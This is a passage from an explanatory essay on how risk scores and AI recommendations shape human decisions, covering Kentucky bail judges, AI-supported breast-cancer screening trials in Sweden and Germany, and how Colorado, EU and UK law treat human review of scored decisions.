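In June 2011, a state law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the checklist stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk". The threshold reflected what legislators wanted rather than what judges had been doing. 90% of cases fell below it, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. A threshold that matched existing practice would have been 4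 points instead of 14.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, measured the law's effect in about 131,000 cases. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail, initially 31%, rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase could come from judges hearing the level for the first time.

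To isolate the recommendation, Albright compared defendants on either side of the threshold. Someone with 13 points is hardly less risky than someone with 14, but was "moderate" instead of "high" and, after June 2011, had the recommendation too. Defendants with 14 points were also more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. The gap in release without money bail between the two sides was 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 after it:

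$$\omega L+F=6.5\qquad\qquad R+L+F=12.7$$

Here $R$ is the effect of the recommendation, $L$ the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", $F$ the effect of the difference in felony records, and $\omega$ the share of cases in which judges already used the risk level before the law. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

$$R=6.2-(1-\omega)L$$

The boundary between low and moderate risk gives an estimate of $\omega$, because the label changes there but the recommendation does not. The gap at that boundary was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, so $\omega$ is about 0.8. If felony records make judges stricter, $F$ is at least zero and $L$ is at most 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points. The recommendation's own effect is then between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Since 16% of defendants just above the threshold were released without money bail, the recommendation made this outcome 30% to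 40% more likely. These ranges treat the measured gaps as exact, although the gaps from before the law come from less than three months of data.

In the other check, Albright looked at defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors. Judges learned nothing new from the label "low", but these defendants' rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

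### Who takes the blame

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes who gets the blame for a mistake. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public sees the error. If a judge keeps someone in jail who would have come to court and stayed out of trouble, nobody can tell. In a slightly simplified form of Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when

$$p_m B > p_d D$$

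where $p_m$ is the chance that the defendant, if released, misses court or is rearrested, $B$ the blame the judge would then face, $p_d$ the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and $D$ what that costs the judge. Suppose $p_m$ is 20%, $B$ is 10, $p_d$ is 50% and $D$ is 3. The left side is 2 and the right side 1.5, so the judge requires bail. If the legislature recommends release, the judge can point to the law when something goes wrong. If that cuts $B$ to 6, the left side falls to 1.2 and the judge releases the same defendant, whose risk has not changed.

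The bail data fit this account but don't measure blame. Judges may also have read the law as an instruction, or accepted the legislature's view of how much risk was tolerable. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* offers some separate support. It reports that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and that they went back to normal soon afterwards.

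Kentucky's default helped protect judges from blame for the decision they had been avoiding, whereas Allegheny's high-risk default favours the decision that is probably already safer for the worker. If a worker dismisses a flagged call and the child is later hurt, the record shows that the worker overrode a warning. An organisation should therefore ask which mistake its staff already fear before setting a default. A default that adds to that fear may make staff cautious for reasons that have little to do with the case.

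This also complicates the argument that a person should decide because someone must answer for the decision. A judge who follows the recommendation still makes the decision, but can shift some of the responsibility to legislators who know nothing about the defendant.

### Defaults, gates and the quality of overrides

After the law, Kentucky's judges still required money bail for about half of the defendants for whom the law recommended release. The effect on jailing was even smaller, partly because many defendants can pay bail. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that releases rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%, whereas full compliance would have added 37 points. The Intercept (2020) reports that the early rise in release without bail had faded by 2016.

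Kentucky then tried an automated gate. Between 2013 and 2017 its counties adopted a programme that released some defendants without asking a judge. To qualify, a defendant needed a minor, non-violent charge and a score below 8 on a different scale, which ran from 2 to 12. About 21% of cases met the conditions. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found these effects on eligible defendants:

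| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Release with no financial conditions | Up 50.5 points, from 19.8% |
| Money bail | Down 20.6 points, from 32.9% |
| Release within a day of arrest | Up 13.7 points, from 76% |
| Total hours in jail before trial | Down 42% |
| Missed court dates | Up 3.3 points |
| Rearrest before trial | Up 0.7 points, within the margin of error |

The 50 points and the earlier 15 are not directly comparable, because the gate covered less serious cases than the recommendation did and release here also meant no fine for later misconduct. The difference is still strikingly large. Judges had given unconditional release to only a fifth of the defendants the state considered among its safest. For each additional missed court date, the programme spared defendants a total of 26 days in jail. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how one values days in jail against missed court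 dates, and a risk score cannot determine that.

Bypassing judges loses something only if their overrides reflect information that the score lacks. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides by these judges were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm didn't have, and to react less to dramatic recent events.

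Overrides can also introduce bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Albright's finding that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk levels more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely, which widened the racial gap further.

Unlike a judge on a short phone call, the hotline workers had handled the hotline call and could look up the records themselves. But access to information probably doesn't fully explain why some judges decided better than others, since they all worked under similar conditions. An agency that relies on human overrides as a safeguard has to check whose overrides help. That is hard with bail, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so a judge who wrongly overrides a recommendation to release may never find out.

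## Breast-cancer screening, where a score sets how many radiologists look

A missed breast cancer, unlike a wrong bail decision, is usually discovered later, because the tumour grows until the woman notices it or another scan shows it. Screening programmes can therefore measure what happens when a score changes how much human attention a case gets. Large studies in Sweden and Germany have done this.

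### Two radiologists for every mammogram

In most of Europe's organised screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. If either sees something suspicious, there is usually a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. 张 (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* that fewer than 1% of mammograms in the United Kingdom show signs of cancer.

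*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. That is one extra cancer for about 2,300 extra readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

Two readers still miss some cancers. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, tend to be more aggressive than those found by screening. When researchers re-examine the previous mammograms, they find highly suspicious signs in 20% to 30% of these cases. A reading method that misses too many cancers should therefore lead to more interval cancers.

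### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled 105,934 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. After each scan, software randomly assigned the images to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. The women and the staff who took the images didn't know the assignment. The radiologists did, but they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

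The commercial system Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated the scale so that each whole-number score would go to roughly a tenth of mammograms. As at the Allegheny hotline, the top score is therefore a rank, not a probability. A low score amounts to high confidence that the mammogram is normal.

| Risk score | Radiologists | What they saw |
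|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | The score |
| 8–9 | One | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |
| Highest 1% (above about 9.8) | Two | The same, with a flag and an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously false |

The marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the images. The second reader of a high-risk mammogram could see the first reader's assessment, which is normal practice in that region.

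The rule was an automated gate in that it removed the second radiologist from more than 90% of the mammograms without anyone deciding case by case. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, and only radiologists could recall a woman or clear her.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports what screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reports the cancers that emerged later, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of these later cancers.

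| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The method passed that test, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers.

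The trial's sensitivity figures look more decisive. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening caught:

$$\frac{338}{338+82}=80.5\%\qquad\qquad\frac{262}{262+93}=73.8\%$$

However, this measure rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if it prevents no interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the gap, but most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those cancers harms the women. Hernström and colleagues found that 53 of the 76 were invasive, meaning that they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue, and that the least aggressive type of non-invasive cancer did not increase. This makes overdiagnosis less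 of a worry, but researchers still need to check whether fewer cancers remain to be found at the next round of screening.

### Where a second reading is worth its cost

After the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues counted cancers by risk score, which shows why the routing rule saves so much work. If second readers' extra finds are spread across the scores in the same way as the cancers that the trial found, the yield of a second reading in score band $b$ is

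$$0.44\times\frac{\text{share of cancers in } b}{\text{share of mammograms in } b}\ \text{ per 1,000}$$

| Risk score | Mammograms | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 | Second readings per extra cancer (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 | 70,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 | 2,900 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 | 190 |

The 70,000 may be too high, because first readers may also tend to miss the faint cancers that get low scores. Even if it is ten times too high, second readings do far more good at a score of 10 than in the lowest band, where ordinary double reading uses about three quarters of them.

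Radiologists are more likely to have found extra cancers because of the displayed scores, the marks and the instruction to recall the top 1% than because of fewer second readings, which could hardly explain the increase. The scores, marks and instruction all left the decision to a person. The trial introduced all these changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also used only one reading centre, 16 mostly experienced radiologists, one make of scanner and one AI system.

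The radiologists did not always follow the instruction. In the first 80,000 women, the system flagged 490 mammograms as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Automatically recalling all 490 would have added 301 recalls to the group's total of 861, an increase of 35%. Some of those 301 women may have had a cancer that the radiologist wrongly dismissed, but an automatic gate would have been much less selective.

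### The German study

PRAIM, a study within Germany's national programme, was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, whatever the AI found.

The software, made by the company Vara, showed radiologists its assessment only when it was confident. It labelled 56.7% of mammograms "normal" in their worklist and selected the most suspicious 1.5% for a "safety net". Radiologists first read the safety-net mammograms without help. If they judged one unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. The remaining mammograms, about 42%, got neither a label nor an alert.

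In the AI group, 3,959 mammograms exceeded the alert threshold. Radiologists initially judged 2,233 of these normal, then saw the alert and changed their minds on 1,077. These second looks led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other radiologist reading the mammogram might have caught a few. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

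PRAIM's labels affected how long radiologists looked at each mammogram. The median reading time was 16 seconds for a mammogram labelled "normal", 30 seconds for one with no label and 99 seconds for a safety-net case. The score also affected when radiologists looked again, whereas MASAI's score changed how many radiologists read each mammogram.

PRAIM's main results depend on a statistical correction:

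| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as recorded | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, as recorded | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After correction, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The correction also changed the recall rate with AI from clearly higher to slightly lower.

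The correction was necessary because radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each mammogram, and they could see the "normal" label before choosing. Some read the "normal" cases with it and then opened the rest in another program, partly because the AI software at first lacked a useful zoom function. This left the control group with a higher share of suspicious mammograms. The researchers learned of the practice during the study and replaced their planned analysis with one that gave the most weight to mammograms that the radiologists reading them were about equally likely to read with or without AI, given the label.

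Such a method can balance the groups only on factors that the researchers include. If radiologists also switched programs when an image looked difficult to them personally, the comparison could still be biased. Reassuringly, the method found almost no effect when it was tested on an imaginary intervention, but MASAI's random assignment protected against all such habits, including those nobody thought of. PRAIM also has no interval cancer results yet, and some of its authors work for Vara. PRAIM's strength is its variety, since it included five makes of scanner and did not select radiologists by experience.

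### Clearing mammograms without a reader

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms labelled "normal". In the AI group, radiologists had recalled 1,905 of those women and found 20 cancers. Without those readings, the recall rate would have been 15% below the control group's, and the detection rate would have been 16.7% above it instead of 17.6%. The programme would have avoided about 95 recalls for each cancer it missed. Whether avoiding those recalls justifies missing those cancers is a value judgment. The calculation excludes any cancers that both the software and the radiologists overlooked.

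A team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested such a gate on 31,301 women in Spain. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that software alone cleared the low-risk examinations and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists read about one third of the examinations.

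Radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower than with ordinary double reading, and cancer detection was 15.2% higher. Recalls were also 14.8% higher, which failed the trial's test for an acceptable increase. The extra recalls and detections must have come from the AI-supported reading of scans the software did not clear, rather than from the gate, because women whose scans it clears are not recalled. A programme might therefore keep the gate and change what radiologists see when they read the other scans.

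Radiologists also read every examination in the trial twice in the usual way, so no woman had to rely on the software's clearance, and the trial did not fully test screening without a radiologist. An earlier Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, also compared methods on the same women. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with a margin of error from 93% to 104%.

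Programmes have moved more cautiously than these results would allow. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun adopting AI-supported screening. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* lists the Danish capital region among the places that already use AI. Detection there rose by one cancer per 1,000 women, while recalls fell by 20.5% and reading workload by 33.5%.

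In November 2026, England began a trial called EDITH, which will involve nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), it will last three years and cost £10 million. 张 reports that at least one radiologist will still read every mammogram. The health service will change its procedure only if the evidence shows that reading with AI is as safe and effective as current practice. EDITH could therefore support removing the second reader, but not removing both readers.

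In a randomised American trial with a planned 400,000 participants, the score is advisory. According to BiotechHunter's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*, radiologists who open an examination will first see a one-page AI report with the overall risk. PRAIM's alerts, by contrast, appeared only after the radiologist had reached a verdict. The American trial's main results are expected in 2028.

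### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

Experiments with individual readers give a much less comfortable picture. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. As *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* gives the results:

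| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | About 80% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | About 80% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | About 80% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong after a wrong suggestion. These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without any advice. A wrong category doesn't always change what happens to the patient. For this reason, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* scored the recommended treatment separately from the category in a simulation where trainee radiologists saw misleading estimates from a language model.

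That simulation counted a trainee's answer as automation bias whenever it matched the model's wrong suggestion, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake alone. The trainees also saw the model's interpretation in words next to its numerical risk, so the design can't separate the effect of the number from that of the suggested answer.

A study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 cases. Where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. With only 30 readings per group in each condition, the study can't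 show that experts are immune, and the mammogram experiment suggests they are not. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* also cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

Advice can also change how sure people are without changing their answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms and could revise their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. Such a reviewer becomes surer without looking at the image again, and anyone who relies on that certainty may count the AI's opinion twice.

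Doctors don't always defer to the AI, and the radiologists in the earlier chest X-ray experiment gave it too little weight. But a screening programme has to work with radiologists who sometimes follow a wrong score.

### Why the programmes did well anyway

The designers of both systems expected the AI to influence radiologists and tried to benefit from that influence. Lång and colleagues wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". A radiologist who knows that cancer is very unlikely should recall fewer healthy women, and one who knows that the risk is high should miss fewer cancers. Eisemann and colleagues similarly suggest that the "normal" label may reduce recalls by exploiting automation bias. Deferring to the score is useful if it is nearly always right in the cases where radiologists defer to it.

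How much harm deference does depends on how often the advice is wrong. If a share $q$ of cases comes with wrong advice, and the advice turns a correct answer into a wrong one in a share $s$ of those cases, the added error rate is

$$q\times s$$

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, $q$ was 0.3. If the very experienced radiologists would otherwise have been right about 80% of the time, $s$ was about 0.35, and wrong advice added errors in roughly 10% of all cases. In MASAI's lowest score band, radiologists found six cancers in 30,464 mammograms, so the known value of $q$ was 0.0002. If they had accepted every low score without looking at the mammogram, they would have missed only six of the 244 cancers found in the AI group. This count excludes cancers that neither the system nor the radiologist noticed, which is why the interval cancer result matters.

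Laboratory experiments need many more errors and cancers than real screening offers, because otherwise there would be too few to measure an effect. For example, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of women with and without cancer. Such experiments show that people can be misled, but not how often it would happen in a screening programme.

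The programmes also tested their thresholds. Earlier studies of the same AI version had found 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers among mammograms with a score of 10, and in MASAI's first analysis the share was 85%. But a threshold needs retesting when it is used in a new place. In MASAI, 7.2% of mammograms got the top score instead of the intended 10%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google tried its mammography system at 12 British sites, the scores had shifted enough that the threshold needed recalibration. If scores drift downwards unnoticed, a rule like MASAI's would send more cancers to only one radiologist.

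Double reading was a second safeguard, which limited the damage from a single mistake. In MASAI, two people still read the mammograms most likely to show cancer, and in PRAIM two people read every mammogram. Radiologists also read each case before seeing the AI's marks or alert, which gave them a chance to form their own opinion, although they could already see MASAI's scores and PRAIM's "normal" labels. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD did not see the AI's results while reading, so the score could not influence their first look, but a high enough score sent the case to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

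Finally, screening programmes can count the cancers they miss, because Sweden's cancer registry records tumours that appear after a normal result. MASAI's researchers had also planned a safety check after 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial if detection had fallen from the usual 5 cancers per 1,000 women to 3.

The programme receives this kind of feedback long before it changes an individual radiologist's habits. Among mammograms scored 7 or lower, a reader in MASAI would see about one cancer in 5,000, which is roughly a year's work for many radiologists. Someone who gradually stops looking closely at these images could go years without noticing a mistake. Lång and colleagues warn that good trial results could encourage such over-reliance. MASAI enrolled women for 20 months, while its radiologists were still getting used to the system, so a programme that adopts the method needs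 to keep counting interval cancers by score after the trial ends.

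## When the law treats a displayed score as the decision

In the breast-screening studies, a radiologist could overrule every score. Recruiters can usually overrule the scores that hiring software gives applicants, too. Under a new Colorado statute, EU data protection law and its UK counterpart, whether a rejection counts as a human decision also depends on what the recruiter did with the score, though each law sets a different threshold. Employers often assume that the power to overrule is enough.

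Suppose a company receives 200 applications for one job, and its software gives each applicant a match score. The recruiter rejects the 120 applicants who scored below 70%, including one who scored 64%, without opening their files. The recruiter then reads the other 80 files and interviews five people. One of them scored 92% but does badly in the interview, and the recruiter rejects that applicant too.

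Colorado's statute covers "scores, or other information" that help someone reach a decision about a person, which would probably include a confidence label beside a recommendation. It therefore matters little here that a match score predicts something about the applicant, like the hotline's risk score, rather than expressing an agent's confidence in its own work.

### Colorado's presumption of influence

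The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential public services. It excludes, among other things, customer-service triage, fraud prevention and medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration. It would therefore not cover the online shop's refunds or mammography software that the agency regulates.

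An employer has duties under the act if it uses software to "materially influence" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. This effect is hard to prove because nobody can observe how the recruiter would have treated the applicant without the score. The legislature therefore let the Attorney General write presumptions, which settle the question unless the employer has evidence to the contrary.

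The Attorney General adopted rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the main ones for people who work in recruitment. Under Rule 6.2, an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it gives a person a rank, score, classification or recommendation and the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. A recruiter who has seen the 92% triggers the presumption, even if the interview mattered far more.

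To rebut the presumption, the employer needs evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the score, and had enough time, expertise and authority to do so properly. A decision that went against the score also counts in the employer's favour. Rule 6.3 gives the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples and interviews every candidate, but also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager relies on the ranking alone and simply gives the job to whoever comes first.

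The Attorney General considered asking for stronger evidence. The August draft offered two standards. Under one, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins describes it, an employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker had recorded a judgement before seeing the output. The Attorney General chose the other, which companies would find easier to meet, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The rejected standard was the better test of independence because it would have required evidence of what the recruiter thought before the score could influence them. Notes from an ordinary review show only that the recruiter read the file, perhaps already looking for reasons why this applicant scored 64%.

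If the presumption stands, the employer can keep using the score but must post a notice that it uses such software and, within 30 days of a rejection, explain the software's role. The applicant can correct factual errors in the data, though not the score itself, and can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to Staney, the rules give the employer 10 days to confirm such a request and 45 days to finish the review. The statute requires a trained reviewer who can override the decision, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output".

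The rules also say that AI "may not assist" in this review. That keeps the second look independent of the first, but it may exclude useful help, such as the AI-selected quotations that at first helped Google DeepMind's raters. Hiding the score and the recommendation would have addressed the main danger while still allowing software to find the relevant passages in a file.

The act does not prohibit the 70% cut-off, or even a gate that rejects applicants without a recruiter. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, and employers normally get 60 days to fix a violation. Staney reports that the rules were not yet final in early December, and that a court had put enforcement on hold while it considered a challenge by the AI developer xAI. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes a stay in a lawsuit against the 2024 law that this act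 replaces. According to the article, the court granted the stay because a replacement was coming, not because it had accepted the challengers' arguments. If Staney means the same order, it may not protect employers from the new act.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or consent, it must let the person state their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The word "solely" seemed to let a company avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result.

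In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder for companies that supply scores to argue that only their clients make decisions (case C-634/21). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and supplies the figure to lenders. Someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details secret, arguing that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

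The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court also saw a gap in SCHUFA's account, under which only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and would get little from the lender, which did not know how the score worked.

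A company that calculates a score can therefore be the decision-maker even if someone at another organization signs every refusal. In the hiring example, the software vendor could be responsible if it scores applicants on its own account, as SCHUFA did. If it only runs the software on the employer's instructions, the employer probably remains responsible.

The judgment doesn't specify how strong the reliance has to be. Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. Advisers at the employment service made the final decision on which group each jobseeker belonged to. The court did not accept that this alone made the decisions human, and sent the case back for findings on how far the estimate determined the result.

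Courts have also examined the reviewers' role. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but it did not convince the court that their part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. As in Colorado, the company that relied on human review had to show that the review was real.

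In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on what people can learn about such decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. An employer could, for example, tell the applicant with 64% that two more years of experience would have brought the score to 71%.

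### Meaningful involvement in the UK and California

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, as a match score does. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, has long advised that token involvement does not qualify. The person has to review the decision before it takes effect and have real discretion to change it.

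An employer whose process fails this test can usually keep using it, because the UK now generally allows significant automated decisions. The employer must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

California's new rules also start on 1 January 2027 and set a similar test. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer is exempt if it can show that a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's act is broader because it also covers tools that only guide or assist a decision, provided they materially influence it.

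### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies software by its purpose, regardless of who makes the final decision. Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates counts as high-risk. The Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions, but not systems that profile people. Recruiting software that displays a match score is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter reads every file carefully.

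Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. A separate article requires employers to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

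The 2010 review of automation bias and Anthropic's trial with testers suggest that knowing about the bias and having the authority to override a score are weak safeguards by themselves. An employer could warn its recruiter about automation bias and provide a prominent override button, and still find that nearly every decision follows the score.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work. If each checker overlooks 40% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, 16% get past both. But if both defer to the same displayed confidence of 97%, the second check may catch nothing more, leaving 40% undetected.

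The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to recruitment software from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. An employer needs to check the amended text to confirm which date applies.

### The same recruiter under each law

| Law | Applicant with 64%, rejected unread | Applicant with 92%, rejected after an interview |
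|---|---|---|
| Colorado act | The score materially influenced the decision, and the employer has no review to offer as a rebuttal | The presumption applies because the recruiter saw the score, but evidence of the interview can probably rebut it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably an automated decision, and unlawful unless an exception applies | Probably a human decision |
| UK law | Probably an automated decision, but generally lawful with safeguards | A human decision if the recruiter's involvement was meaningful |
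| EU AI Act, once the duties apply | A high-risk system that needs human oversight | The same |

The recruiter pressed the button in both cases, but for the first applicant the recruiter only applied a rule that would have given the same result without a person. That makes the first decision an automated gate, even though a person carried it out. The laws differ mainly in how they treat such gates. Article 22 restricts them, while Colorado and the UK allow them under certain conditions.

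The employer could argue that a person chose the 70% threshold. Crenshaw (2026) makes a related argument for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw wants Colorado to exclude tools that apply cut-offs people set in advance, because these tools exercise no discretion. That is reasonable for a requirement anyone can check, such as a nursing licence. A cut-off on a match score is different, because the software's scoring still determines which applicants fall below it.

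The second applicant's case is less clear than the table suggests. The 92% might have led the recruiter to expect a brilliant candidate and judge an average interview harshly. The score would then have affected the outcome even though the recruiter decided against it. An employer would miss this influence if it counted every disagreement with the software as proof of independence.

### Whether the rules punish honest review or reward a token one

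Crenshaw's main objection concerns an October draft of the Colorado rules. It presumed influence when a reviewer had seen an output and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer and an accurate tool will often agree. The arithmetic supports the point. If recruiter and software each judge 80% of applicants correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on

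$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$$

or 68% of applicants, even if neither knows what the other thinks. The more accurate both become, the more often they agree.

Crenshaw asked the Attorney General to drop the condition about consistent outcomes and to use the quality of the review as the standard. In the adopted rule, as Staney quotes it, seeing the score is enough to trigger the presumption. The change may therefore have widened the presumption. Under the October draft, it would not have arisen if the reviewer disagreed with the score, but now the reviewer has to use that disagreement as rebuttal evidence.

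The reply to Crenshaw is that a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence. The employer controls the screen, the records and the recruiter's workload, and a rejected applicant sees none of them. If the presumption is mistaken, the employer has to provide a notice, an explanation and perhaps a review, but is not thereby found to have discriminated. Displayed scores also do influence people, even the radiologists who gave an AI's probabilities too little weight.

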